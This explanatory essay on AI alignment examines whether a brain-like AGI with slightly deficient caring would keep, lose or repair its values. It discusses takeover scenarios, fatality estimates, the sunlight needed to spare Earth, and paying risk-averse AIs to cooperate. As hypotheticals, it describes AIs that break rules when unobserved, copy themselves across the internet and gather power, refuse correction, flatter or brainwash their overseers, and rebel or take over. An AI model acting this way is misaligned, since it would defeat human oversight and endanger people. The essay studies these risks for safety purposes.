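Byrnes expects a brain-like AGI to reason like the realistic agent. In *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI* (2023), he asks whether an AI that wanted human flourishing would deceive itself into believing people were flourishing. He compares the AI to someone who loves the moon and hears that a supervillain is about to blow it up. That person wouldn't change their own mind so that "the moon" meant a paper circle taped to the ceiling, because they would judge the plan by what they value now. One reader remarked that humans fail at this all the time.

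The argument for goal preservation depends on an agent having one coherent set of aims, foreseeing the effects of each change, and changing only when it decides to. Even such an agent may have reasons to trade away its aims. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), from Omohundro's website, suggests that a very poor system might accept payment to promote a marketer's products, and that a criminal one might agree to "rehabilitation". Programmers could therefore get a deficient AI to accept repair by threatening to shut it down, but only while they could carry out the threat.

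In his talk, Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with another exception. An agent might give itself a desire for revenge, even revenge that would leave it worse off, and let others see this desire so that they would be afraid to harm the agent. An AI whose programmers had carefully left out spite could have a reason to add it.

### Selling a scruple in small pieces

In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, Scott Alexander describes a series of small changes that ends in disaster. Gandhi refuses an offer of $1 million to take a pill that would turn him into a murderer. He would probably accept the same money for a pill that made him 1 per cent less reluctant to murder, since he would still be very unlikely to kill anyone and could give the money to charity, but he then gets the same offer again.

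The original Gandhi might want to stop after five pills, with 95 per cent of his reluctance to murder left. But by the time he decides about the sixth pill, he has only that 95 per cent, and he wouldn't much mind falling to 90. If every version of Gandhi is comfortable becoming 5 per cent more murderous, he will keep taking pills and end up killing indiscriminately.

By the formula above, an agent that lowers its weight by 0.01 loses only 0.06 units by its own standards at the time. If someone pays 1 unit for each such step, an agent with a slight deficit, at 0.9, that looks only one step ahead will accept. So will each of its later versions, until the weight reaches zero after 90 steps and the agent no longer cares at all. The original agent would have valued the payments at 90 units and the loss of all its caring at 486.

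Alexander proposes that Gandhi commit in advance to a stopping point, which Alexander calls a Schelling fence. Gandhi could give his most valuable possessions to a friend, who would destroy them if Gandhi took a sixth pill. For the agent paid 1 unit per step, the best place for a fence is 0.82, where the payments exceed the loss by the most.

An agent with perfect foresight would stop without a fence. With its caring at 0.16, it foresees sliding to zero and accepts, since 16 payments outweigh a loss of 15.36. At 0.17 it refuses, because the same slide would bring 17 payments but a loss of 17.34. An agent slightly above 0.17 can safely accept, because it knows that its later self will stop there. By the same reasoning, the slide also stops at 0.34, 0.51, 0.68 and 0.85. The agent that starts at 0.9 therefore takes five payments and stops at 0.85. The earlier agent had the same caring and the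 same offers, but slid to zero because it lacked this foresight.

### Drives that edit one another

An agent with both Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward has more than one aim. Omohundro observes that a system made of many parts is often irrational as a whole because its parts rationally pursue conflicting aims. In an AI that can rewrite itself, one drive might then lead it to edit another. If honesty kept making people miserable, for instance, sympathy might give the AI a reason to weaken its pride in honesty. Sympathy might also lead it to wear down society's norms, but editing itself would be quicker.

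Byrnes argues in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) that goal preservation applies mainly to desires about the distant future. A man who has spent years on a nuclear disarmament project will refuse a drug that would leave him content with the world as it is, because his project would fail if he took it. A desire to act kindly today doesn't give an agent the same reason to make sure it will be kind next year. If Byrnes is right, an AI that edits itself is likely to protect its long-term projects and sacrifice its everyday decency, even if that decency was strong to begin with.

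Conflict between drives could also lead to repair. Byrnes regards goal preservation as a very strong default but not a certainty, because an agent may have other desires that welcome some changes. He points out that radical teenagers tell their friends to shoot them if they ever become conservative, yet many people are glad of how their desires have changed with age, though he concedes that a cynic would call this rationalisation. An AI with slightly weak sympathy but a healthy pride in being good might want to be kinder, and could modify itself to become so.

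### Learning without deciding

A brain-like AGI could also change without deciding to, because its rewards would keep adjusting its desires. Similarly, a person who tries a new activity and enjoys it gains a desire they didn't choose.

An agent can avoid some of these changes, but only those it foresees. Byrnes has never smoked because he doesn't want to become addicted, and an AGI might likewise avoid certain experiences or turn down its own learning rate.

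This kind of learning could enlarge a small deficit. Byrnes imagines an AGI whose reward depends only on what it visibly does and what happens in the world. It breaks a rule slightly, gets what it wants and isn't caught, so it learns that it can benefit from breaking rules unobserved. Its desire to do so grows stronger each time, until it copies itself across the internet and starts gathering power.

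Byrnes contrasts this with how he would treat aliens he will never meet. Suppose an all-powerful being called Omega offers to protect 100,000 people from HIV if he lets it put a speck of dust in one alien's eye. He would accept. Each day Omega offers a worse deal, until it proposes to destroy a planet of billions of happy aliens in exchange for a small bubble tea for his spouse. He would refuse, even though nobody would ever know. Thinking about the aliens' suffering is unpleasant in itself, so he never gets the kind of unpunished reward that corrupts the AGI.

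On his account, people keep this reaction because the brain's detector for other people learns only when somebody is physically present. If it also learned when nobody was there, people might gradually unlearn compassion for anyone they couldn't see. An engineered drive with the right strength but the wrong rule for when to learn could therefore produce caring at first and later stop producing it.

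### Whether to keep updating

Programmers would have to decide how long an AGI's gut reactions, such as its sense of what is honest, should keep changing. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* calls this the "visceral reaction updating dilemma", which underlies the pessimist's earlier doubts about pride in honesty.

If the AGI keeps updating, it faces the problem known as Goodhart's Law, where a measure stops being reliable once someone optimizes for it. If it stops updating, its old reactions lose their meaning as its understanding of the world changes.

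Continuing to update an AGI's desires affects a slight deficit differently from stopping early. Continued updating brings the desires ever closer to the reward function, including any mistakes in it. Byrnes calls this over-sculpting in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*. Stopping too soon, or under-sculpting, preserves whatever desires the AGI has at that moment, which might depend on the order of its experiences or even on a random seed.

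Stopping doesn't guarantee that the AGI will keep caring as much as it did. Suppose it has learned to value "human flourishing" and then meets a situation in which the familiar signs of flourishing conflict with each other. Byrnes suggests that it might form a preference almost at random, or dislike every option and do nothing. It might also abandon the old concept and build new ones that it has no feelings about, and so become indifferent to people. Researchers disagree about how bad such a failure would be. Byrnes expects it to be blatant, but he calls this expectation a "vibe" and says he has no crisp argument for it.

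An AGI with social drives might avoid some of this trouble. Byrnes thinks people judge whether a strange future would be good by repeatedly consulting their own social instincts. An AGI with only a learned concept of flourishing couldn't do that, but one with Sympathy Reward could. If its sympathy were slightly off, it would get a slightly wrong answer each time, which is better than having nothing to consult. One reader thought language models already reason about unfamiliar cases from moral intuitions they picked up in training, and that much of human morality comes from culture anyway.

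Byrnes's "value drift dilemma" concerns particular values, such as the belief that torture is bad. If programmers don't lock in such values, nobody can work out what the AGI will want after radical changes in technology and understanding. If they do lock them in, Byrnes worries that the AGI could never improve on its values and might apply them badly in a changed world.

He finds both branches of both dilemmas intuitively unacceptable. For a while he would reject one approach because of one branch, then its replacement because of the other. If he had to choose, he would mostly keep updating and leave values unlocked, as human societies do. A slight deficit could then shrink or grow.

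### A rule for repeated revision

A simple rule shows how repeated revision could create a threshold. Suppose the critical caring weight is 0.6, and each revision increases an agent's distance from it by half:

new weight = 0.6 + 1.5 × (old weight − 0.6).

| Revisions | Agent that starts at 0.55 | Agent that starts at 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.85 |
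| 6 | 0.03 | 1.17 |

The two agents start nearly alike, but after six revisions one hardly cares about people and the other counts their losses more heavily than its own. No single revision causes a jump. An agent that starts at 0.59 would take 11 revisions to reach zero and would still be at about 0.58 after the first two, so an early test might miss the decline.

If each revision instead halves the distance from 0.6, both agents approach 0.6. This removes the difference between them but does not repair the deficit if people need a weight of 1. Revisions repair a deficit only if they move the agent towards the intended weight. If each revision halves the distance from 1, an agent at 0.9 moves to 0.95, then 0.975, and is above 0.998 after six revisions. Perfect goal preservation leaves the deficit unchanged.

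The numbers are only illustrative, and nothing suggests that a real AI would have a critical weight of 0.6. Researchers could find out which case applied by making copies of an agent with slightly different caring weights, letting each copy revise itself once, and comparing the weights before and after. In the table's example, copies at 0.55 and 0.65 would move to 0.525 and 0.675, so the gap between them would grow from 0.10 to 0.15. A growing gap would mean that revision enlarges small differences. If the gap shrank, the researchers would still need to check what weight the copies were approaching.

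Researchers would have to repeat the test at several starting values of the caring weight, because gaps could grow around one value and shrink around another. They would also have to repeat it as the agent became more capable and found new ways to revise itself. They would need to infer the weight from the agent's choices accurately enough to detect a change of a few hundredths.

### Whether nearly good values lead to better ones

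Some researchers expect an AI to correct small errors in its values. Paul Christiano has argued this about corrigibility, an AI's disposition to help people and accept their corrections, and Roger Dearnaley has argued it about nearly good values. They describe such values as a basin of attraction, a set of starting points that all lead to the same place. One reason to believe this is that an AI that cares what people want, and knows its values may be slightly wrong, has a motive to find and fix any mistakes.

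An agent would accept correction only if its desire for correction outweighed its reasons to keep its present aims. For the agent with the 100 varied acts, moving from a weight *w* to a weight of 1 loses 600(1 − *w*)² by its present standards. Suppose that being as its programmers intended is worth 50 units to it. At a weight of 0.75 the loss is 37.5, so it accepts the correction and ends at 1. At 0.70 the loss is 54, so it refuses and stays at 0.70. The threshold between accepting and refusing is about 0.71.

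A defect could also weaken the desire for correction. If that desire is worth 50 units at full caring and shrinks in proportion to the caring weight, the edge of the basin rises to 0.75. Programmers might widen the basin by offering the correction in small steps, like Gandhi's pills in reverse, since the agent loses only 0.06 units with each step of 0.01. But an agent with enough foresight would see where the steps led and might refuse the first one.

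In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, the optimist suggests that corrigibility is a basin of attraction. The pessimist doesn't see how this applies to brain-like AGI and dismisses the idea as "wishful thinking". Byrnes doesn't give his own verdict on basins, but he concludes that making an AI corrigible would be harder and work less well than his preferred plan, which is to make an AI that wants to find the truth and share it.

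The pessimist doubts that an AI's desire for correction would work as intended. An AI that wanted people's immediate approval would flatter them, and one that wanted their eventual approval would brainwash them. Either AI could end a disagreement about its values by changing people's minds, which would leave the deficit in place with no one to object to it. So the basin would have to consist of AIs that want to be right about what people value, not just AIs that want people to agree with them.

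Byrnes thinks his own proposals would be "reflectively stable, if they work at all", meaning that an AI with the intended values would not, on reflection, want to change them. He says he hasn't thought about this carefully and may be missing something. The pessimist doubts that such a convoluted plan would survive an AI's unprecedented ability to modify itself.

The link between loving to understand things and taking pride in explaining them honestly may be a weakness. Byrnes used to attribute this link partly to people mistakenly assuming that others share their tastes. A smart AGI would soon discover such a mistake, and might then lose the pride that depended on it. Byrnes now leans towards a different explanation, a kind of cross-talk between thoughts. This doesn't require a false belief, so the link could last. He considers the question very important and remains quite uncertain about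 the answer.

Even if he is right about stability, his claim is about plans that work. An AI with a caring weight of 0.9 might be as content with its values as one with a weight of 1, and would then keep its deficit permanently.

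## Whether partial caring is safe at high capability

People might have to live with such a deficit, and whether they could do so safely depends on what "safe" means. It might mean only that people survive, that they also keep control of their own lives, or that the future turns out about as good as it could be.

An AI could meet the first standard and fail the other two. Most people care a little about cows and wouldn't hurt one for no reason. Cows are in no danger of dying out, but people decide where they live and when they die. An AI that cared about us as much as we care about cows might keep humanity alive but make the same decisions for us.

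### What it would cost to spare Earth

Even a trace of concern might be enough for survival, because a very powerful AI could spare people at almost no cost to itself. Sunlight is the usual example. Imagine that an AI surrounds the Sun with solar collectors but leaves a gap so that Earth stays lit. Sunlight spreads evenly over a sphere whose radius is Earth's distance from the Sun, *d*, and Earth, whose own radius is *r*, catches a disc of it. Earth's share is therefore

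π*r*² / 4π*d*² = (*r* / 2*d*)².

Earth receives about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's light, given its radius of about 6.4 million metres and its distance from the Sun of about 150 billion metres. Yudkowsky uses this figure in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, a 2024 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. He compares asking a superintelligence to spare Earth this sunlight to asking Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, for $77.

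The amount of sunlight the AI would give up would depend on the engineering, because the gap has to follow Earth around its orbit. If the collectors couldn't move aside, the AI would have to leave open a whole ring as wide as Earth, or about 4 parts in 100,000 of the sphere. The same fraction of Arnault's fortune would be about $7 million. Keeping people alive without the planet would take far less energy. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need 800 gigawatts, or about two parts in a quadrillion of the Sun's output.

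An AI that spares people might lose more from delay than from lost sunlight. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt considers an AI that has taken over and is expanding its industry as fast as it can, which might mean boiling the oceans with waste heat or taking the biosphere apart for materials. Keeping people alive would probably delay it by less than a month, and Greenblatt thinks it would lose well under a billionth of the resources that AIs would eventually control.

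The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano guesses that an AI could gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing everyone. He points out that a trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and that people would spend much more than that on causes they barely care about, such as treating fictional characters well.

### Whether an AI would pay a small price

Yudkowsky replies that an AI would still give something up by sparing Earth, even if the loss were small. Arnault won't send a stranger $77 just because he can afford it. If he gave away his whole fortune at random, $77 at a time, he would run out after about 2.2 billion gifts, and he could spend $77 on far more things than that. An AI with no interest in people would likewise have no reason to leave Earth its sunlight rather than use it for something else.

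Yudkowsky doubts that such an AI would be content with only some of the sunlight. Companies train AIs to persist with hard problems, and would replace one that settled for a solar panel in the woods. An AI might also have a hundred different wants, and it would have reason to take all the sunlight if more energy could always satisfy even one of them a little better.

He also doubts that people could trade for their sunlight. They would have to use it to make something worth more to the AI than what the AI could make with the same sunlight. Economists have shown that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, but this assumes that both countries continue to exist. Horses could still do useful work after cars arrived, but that work wasn't always worth the cost of their hay.

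All of this concerns an AI that doesn't care about people at all, and Christiano mainly disputes how likely such an AI is. In a 2023 online debate with Nate Soares of MIRI, he used "kindness" to mean a willingness to spend resources to help weak beings get what they want. He thinks humanity as a whole would spend more than a millionth of its resources this way.

Christiano gives several reasons to expect a little kindness from AIs. Humans are the only intelligent species we can examine, and they have it. An AI's preferences will probably be a jumble, and the more separate parts they have, the more likely it is that one of them is kindness. A little kindness uses so few resources that neither evolution nor training would do much to remove it. Developers also train AIs to imitate people and to seem kind.

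The last reason applies more to language models than to a brain-like AGI. But a brain-like AGI with slightly faulty social drives is in some ways more likely to be kind than the AIs Christiano had in mind, because its programmers would have tried to make it care. If its caring weight came out at 0.9 instead of 1, that would still be far more than a trillionth.

Even with a weight of 0.9, an AI that added up the two sides' sunlight would still keep all of it, as in the earlier example of dividing resources. The argument that people would survive works only if the AI responds to how much they would lose, as one with Sympathy Reward probably would. Billions of deaths would then outweigh a tiny increase in its income.

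Very slight caring might also not last. Christiano concedes that an AI would eventually lose its kindness if it were trained long enough on cases where kindness was a serious handicap. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly “nice”?* extends this worry to AIs that build other AIs. Many generations might compete before one was powerful enough to protect people, and that competition could gradually eliminate such slight caring.

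Both sides therefore agree that sparing people would take few of an AI's resources, and that this alone wouldn't lead it to spare them. Yudkowsky argues that an AI wouldn't care about people in a way that gave it a reason to use those resources, while Christiano thinks no one can be confident of that.

### When a small motive isn't enough

Greenblatt thinks it about 85 per cent likely that an AI that had taken over would have at least a small motive to keep people alive. That motive could be caring about them, or expecting a reward for sparing them from some other civilisation, perhaps one the AI could never contact and whose behaviour it could only predict. He gives a 20 per cent chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough, which leaves about a 70 per cent chance that the AI has such a motive and that it is enough to keep people alive.

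A small motive could fail because the AI is impatient. If an AI valued results 5 per cent less for each year it had to wait, a month's delay would reduce the value of everything it wanted by about 0.4 per cent, which is about 4 million times as much as a billionth of that value. Competition could have the same effect, since an AI that paused for a month might lose most of its share to a rival that didn't. An AI might also never get round to such a minor priority, as people and organisations often don't.

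A small motive to spare people would protect them even less if killing them helped the AI win or keep power, because sparing them would then mean giving up a large gain. Weak AIs are more dangerous than strong ones in this respect, because they would find it harder to take over without killing many people. Taking all these dangers together, Greenblatt guesses that a takeover would kill about half of the people alive and have about a 25 per cent chance of killing everyone.

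He calls these notes low-effort and the subject very speculative. One reader who accepted most of the framework put the chance of an AI having even a small motive at 10 to 15 per cent, mostly because of possible dealings with aliens. The reader gave only about 1 per cent to training making an AI care about people in the right way, and thought developers who instilled such caring would probably have prevented the takeover too.

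Survival could also take forms that few people would choose. In his Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt estimates that preserving Earth would take more resources than keeping people alive in shelters, which would take more than scanning their brains and running them as software. Scanning and running people might take only about a trillionth of the AI's resources. If preserving the planet took a billionth, an AI willing to spend a hundredth of that on people could save them but not their planet. Greenblatt counts scanning people's brains as killing them if they wouldn't agree to it on reflection.

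An AI could also spare the resources to guard people closely. Soares argued that killing people might be easier than watching them well enough to stop them building a rival AI. Another participant in the debate replied that several superintelligent guards for every person would still use far less than a trillionth of the AI's resources. This is a reason to expect people to survive, but with several guards each, they would have little control over their lives.

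### Whether a little kindness would be the right kind

Soares agrees that people might have a decent future if an AI spent even a trillionth of its resources on satisfying their preferences in precisely the right way. He doubts that a slightly kind AI would find the right way, because there are many ways to satisfy someone's preferences. An AI that granted wishes might leave only the people who wished most carefully alive and well. If it granted a baby's wishes, it would have to decide whether the baby should grow up.

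He also doubts that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. If people met a young alien civilisation, he thinks they would be more inclined to teach the aliens the meaning of friendship than to give them what they wanted. A person might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of every fish, but not if the same $5 could turn the fish into wiser creatures they liked better. An AI might feel the same about people, and so spend that trillionth of its resources on an improved version of them.

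Christiano answers that ordinary helpers ask the people they are helping, and try something else if those people object. Trying to respect someone's preferences usually includes respecting their autonomy, so an AI wouldn't need a perfect theory of what people want to avoid killing them. Another participant adds that anyone unsure how to help an alien species could just leave it alone.

Soares replied that people might never object, because an AI could lead them through a series of changes, each of which they approved, to a result they would have rejected at the start. He compared this to giving teenagers the power to commit themselves permanently to their current philosophies. By the end of the exchange he was somewhat more open to the idea that an AI would keep people alive and change them to suit itself, but the only probability he gave for this was a lower bound of about one in a thousand.

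For a brain-like AGI, this disagreement is partly about which drive the programmers got wrong. An AI with intact Approval Reward would have some respect for people's wishes and might well consult them, as Christiano expects. An AI with only Sympathy Reward would care how people felt about the result, but it could make them feel good about almost anything.

Soares and Yudkowsky argue in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that alignment isn't a single scale. An AI that acts nicely 95 per cent of the time isn't necessarily 95 per cent nice, because it might act nicely for many different reasons, and most of them wouldn't lead it to give people a small, pleasant part of the future. This is a good objection to measuring an AI's caring by its everyday conduct. The objection is weaker when an AI's only known fault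 is a slightly weak drive, because its errors then do lie on something like a single scale.

### When partial caring is worse than none

An AI that doesn't care about people interferes with them only when they are in its way or have something it can use, but one that cares about them in a distorted way has a reason to interfere regardless.

Suppose an AI can take people's land for a project of its own, leave them alone, or remake them into a version it prefers. The land is worth 1 unit to the project, and remaking people takes another unit of effort. The AI's concern for people has a strength *c*. Leaving them alone satisfies that concern by 1 and remaking them satisfies it by 3. Compared with taking the land, which scores zero, the other two choices score

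leave alone: *c* − 1

remake: 3*c* − 2.

The AI takes the land when *c* is below 0.67 and remakes people when *c* is above it. However large *c* becomes, the AI never leaves people alone, because remaking them always satisfies its concern more than leaving them alone would. If programmers saw the AI neglecting people and responded by strengthening its concern past this threshold, it would start remaking them instead.

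Now suppose the project has no use for the land. An AI with no concern for people leaves them alone because it has nothing to gain from them, but one with *c* above 0.5 remakes them. Caring is then worse than indifference if people would rather stay as they are. A further motive, respect for their wishes, protects them. In the first example, with *c* at 2, remaking people scores 4 and leaving them alone scores 1, so the AI would leave them alone if overriding their wishes lowered its score by more than 3.

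Training could distort an AI's caring, because people feature heavily in it and the AI might end up with strong preferences about them that nobody intended. Greenblatt mentions an AI that rewires everyone's brain to approve of it. The reader who gave such low odds imagines simplified copies of people telling the AI all day that it has done amazing work. Another participant in the debate with Soares suggests that an AI might take an idealised human as its standard and prefer it to the people who exist.

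Greenblatt thinks such preferences are unlikely to determine what happens to people, partly because an AI that reflected on its values would probably settle on something less specific than the condition of the people who happened to be alive. He estimates about an 8 per cent chance that these preferences would lead an AI to kill many people, and a 4 per cent chance that they would lead it to kill everyone. He also thinks some outcomes could be as bad as death or worse, for example if an AI harmed people to carry out a threat against someone who cared about them.

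Whether distorted caring is worse than none also depends on what an indifferent AI would do. If it would kill everyone to gain a billionth more resources, many people would prefer to live under an AI with strange ideas about what was good for them. Byrnes writes that a universe devoted to bliss is "not the worst possible future, as these things go", although he thinks nearly everyone would want something better. If the indifferent AI were weak or had no use for Earth, the same people would be better off with it than with the AI whose caring was distorted.

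### Paying an AI that dislikes risk

In *Risk-Averse AIs* (Forethought, 2026), William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley propose training AIs to value each extra unit of resources less than the one before, as a safeguard in case their caring goes wrong. Such an AI would take a certain $40 over an even chance of $100 or nothing. Even if its values turned out badly, it would tend to prefer a modest but reliable payment to a gamble on taking over the world.

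One formula that has this effect values *x* dollars at

1 − e^(−*x*/100).

The AI values all the resources in the universe at 1, $500 at 0.993 and a sure $40 at 0.33. It values an even chance of $100 at 0.32, so it takes the $40 instead. If people reliably pay it $500 to cooperate, and a failed rebellion would leave it with nothing, it will rebel only if its chance of success is above 99.3 per cent. An AI that valued every dollar equally would prefer even a 1 per cent chance of all the resources in the universe to the $500.

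According to a forum summary of *Risk-Averse AIs*, people could pay a risk-averse AI to reveal that its values were wrong, which would let them study the problem, or to do the research needed to align more powerful AIs later. The summary gives two main reasons why training an AI to be risk-averse could succeed: risk aversion is a broad target, and trainers can reward it accurately. Programmers who had failed to get an AI's compassion exactly right might still make it cautious.

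A contract with an AI would work only if the AI believed that people would pay. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, MacAskill calls for institutions that would make such contracts credible. Grace observes that many people who would otherwise do harm refrain because it isn't in their interest, but she expects incentives to be less reliable for more capable agents.

Forethought acknowledges that the proposal fails for an AI that is nearly certain to win. Under the formula, an AI whose chance of success rose steadily would cooperate until its chance reached 99.3 per cent and then rebel, when people could do almost nothing about it. One reader worried that payments would therefore prevent the small, failed rebellions that might have warned people. Another replied that an AI paid to show convincing evidence of its own misalignment would give the same warning without the damage.

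A little caring might close some of this gap. An AI certain of success would gain only 0.007 by rebelling instead of taking $500, so it would still cooperate if it valued people's freedom at more than 0.007. The same concern would hardly affect an AI that valued every dollar equally and could gain a universe by rebelling. A weak social drive and risk aversion could therefore protect people together where neither would alone, provided the AI cared about people's freedom and not some distorted idea of their good.

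Training could fail here too. *Can risk aversion learned at low stakes generalize* points out that developers can only train an AI in settings they control, and must then hope that its caution carries over to other settings. In a discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, one of its authors was unsure whether anyone could make superintelligent AIs reliably risk-averse. He thought the chances were high enough to be worth trying, and somewhat higher for the less powerful AIs that would come first.

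### Rebellion, flattery or honest advice

Byrnes objects that a risk-averse AI might choose to flatter people. The exchange appears in the comments on *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*. He imagines a company that keeps a risk-averse superintelligence under control and asks it how to stop anyone else from releasing a rogue AI. The company can't tell whether the advice is good until it is too late. The AI has three options:

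| The AI's choice | What happens |
|---|---|
| Rebel | Even odds that it takes control of the universe, or gets nothing and a rogue AI later destroys it |
| Give flattering advice | People like the plan and pay $500, the plan fails, and a rogue AI destroys it |
| Give honest advice | With probability *X*, people accept the plan, pay $500 and stay safe; otherwise it gets nothing and a rogue AI destroys it |

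Honest advice is worse for the AI than rebelling unless *X* is above 50 per cent, because even the good outcome of honest advice is less attractive to the AI than ruling the universe. Byrnes thinks people shouldn't expect *X* to be that high, because the world would be so hard to protect from rogue AIs.

A high *X* might not be enough either. Suppose the AI can enjoy its $500 before the rogue AI arrives. By the earlier formula, flattering advice is then worth 0.993 and rebelling is worth 0.5. Honest advice is worth at most *X*, since no outcome is worth more than 1. If *X* is 80 per cent, the AI prefers flattery to honest advice, and honest advice to rebelling. It gives honest advice only if *X* is above 99.3 per cent. The risk aversion that makes it accept $500 instead of rebelling also makes it accept $500 for a plan it knows will fail.

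Thornley considers a case in which honest advice leads to catastrophe 99 per cent of the time. The AI may still prefer giving that advice to a rebellion with even odds of success if it has at least a 49.5 per cent chance of "banking" something first, meaning that it achieves part of its goal before the catastrophe. An AI that wanted paperclips could spend its payment on making some at once. Thornley thinks almost all goals allow for this. But he compares honest advice only with rebellion, and an AI paid for flattery could bank that payment just as easily.

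The reader who had recommended the proposal to Byrnes argued instead that if people trusted the AI to act on its own plans, it wouldn't need to persuade them of anything, so honest work would almost always succeed. The reader conceded that Byrnes had "genuinely found a flaw", and that the plan would fail if rogue AIs were so hard to stop that people wouldn't be safe even if they trusted the risk-averse AI completely.

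Byrnes responded that this replaces one problem with another. While people check the AI's plans, they may reject good ones and reward bad ones that sound better. Once they stop checking, the AI can leave without rebelling. It might then run a hundred copies of itself, each earning an income, and have no special reason to care about a $500 offer from its makers. The reader replied that the proposed AIs don't become more willing to gamble as they grow richer. That is true of the formula above, but an AI that can earn $500 elsewhere doesn't need people to provide it, even if it still wants the money.

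Byrnes has the stronger argument about superintelligence. But his example doesn't count against paying a weaker AI for work that people can check, such as proof that it has been cheating. It also doesn't apply to an AI that takes pride in telling the truth. Flattering people would be a loss to such an AI, and if that loss were greater than about 0.2, the AI would choose honest advice when *X* is 80 per cent. A risk-averse AI with no social drives would not have this reason to give honest advice.

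### How much of the best future would remain

Even if people stayed alive and free, the future might be much worse than it could have been. An AI that left them only the sunlight that reaches Earth would take more than 99.9999999 per cent of the Sun's energy. This might be no loss to someone who mainly wants a safe and comfortable life on Earth, but it would be an almost total loss to someone who thinks twice as many happy lives are twice as good. Christiano shares part of this second concern, and thinks handing the universe to AI would be a grave decision even if the AI spared everyone alive.

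In a 2025 paper for Forethought, Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill argued that the best futures may be a narrow target. A society could be rich, peaceful and free and still lose most of its potential value through a single moral mistake, such as mistreating digital minds or using the resources of space badly. Many past societies thought well of themselves while keeping slaves, so people can't assume they would notice such a mistake.

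The argument is strongest if the things that make a future good multiply together. Suppose there are ten of them, each scored from 0 to 1. If all ten score 0.9, their product is 0.35, so a modest shortfall everywhere loses nearly two-thirds of the value. If nine score 1 and one scores 0.05, the product is 0.05. Averaging the scores instead gives 0.90 in the first case and about 0.91 in the second, so many imperfect futures would still score well. Partial caring could be nearly harmless or nearly ruinous by this standard, depending on whether the scores should be multiplied or averaged, a question in ethics that nobody has settled.

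If the target is narrow, people who care as much as anyone does could easily miss it too, so its narrowness isn't an objection specific to AIs that care slightly too little. Grace expects an AI with values in the human range to do no worse than other people, but accepts that either the AI or other people could cause an enormous loss for someone whose own values would have led to a vastly better future.

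The case against partial caring at high capability is more of an objection to letting any one set of values decide the future permanently. In the interview with Wiblin, MacAskill says people shouldn't aim for a particular utopia, because they don't know enough about what the best future would be. An AI with a slight deficit in caring that left people in charge would give them time to find both their mistakes and the AI's. If it took charge instead, it might make its omissions permanent, even if it were kinder than many human rulers. Byrnes worries about this even in an AI that works as intended. If it ruled alone and didn't defer to people, anything its programmers had left out, such as a feeling for laughter or love, might be missing from the whole future.
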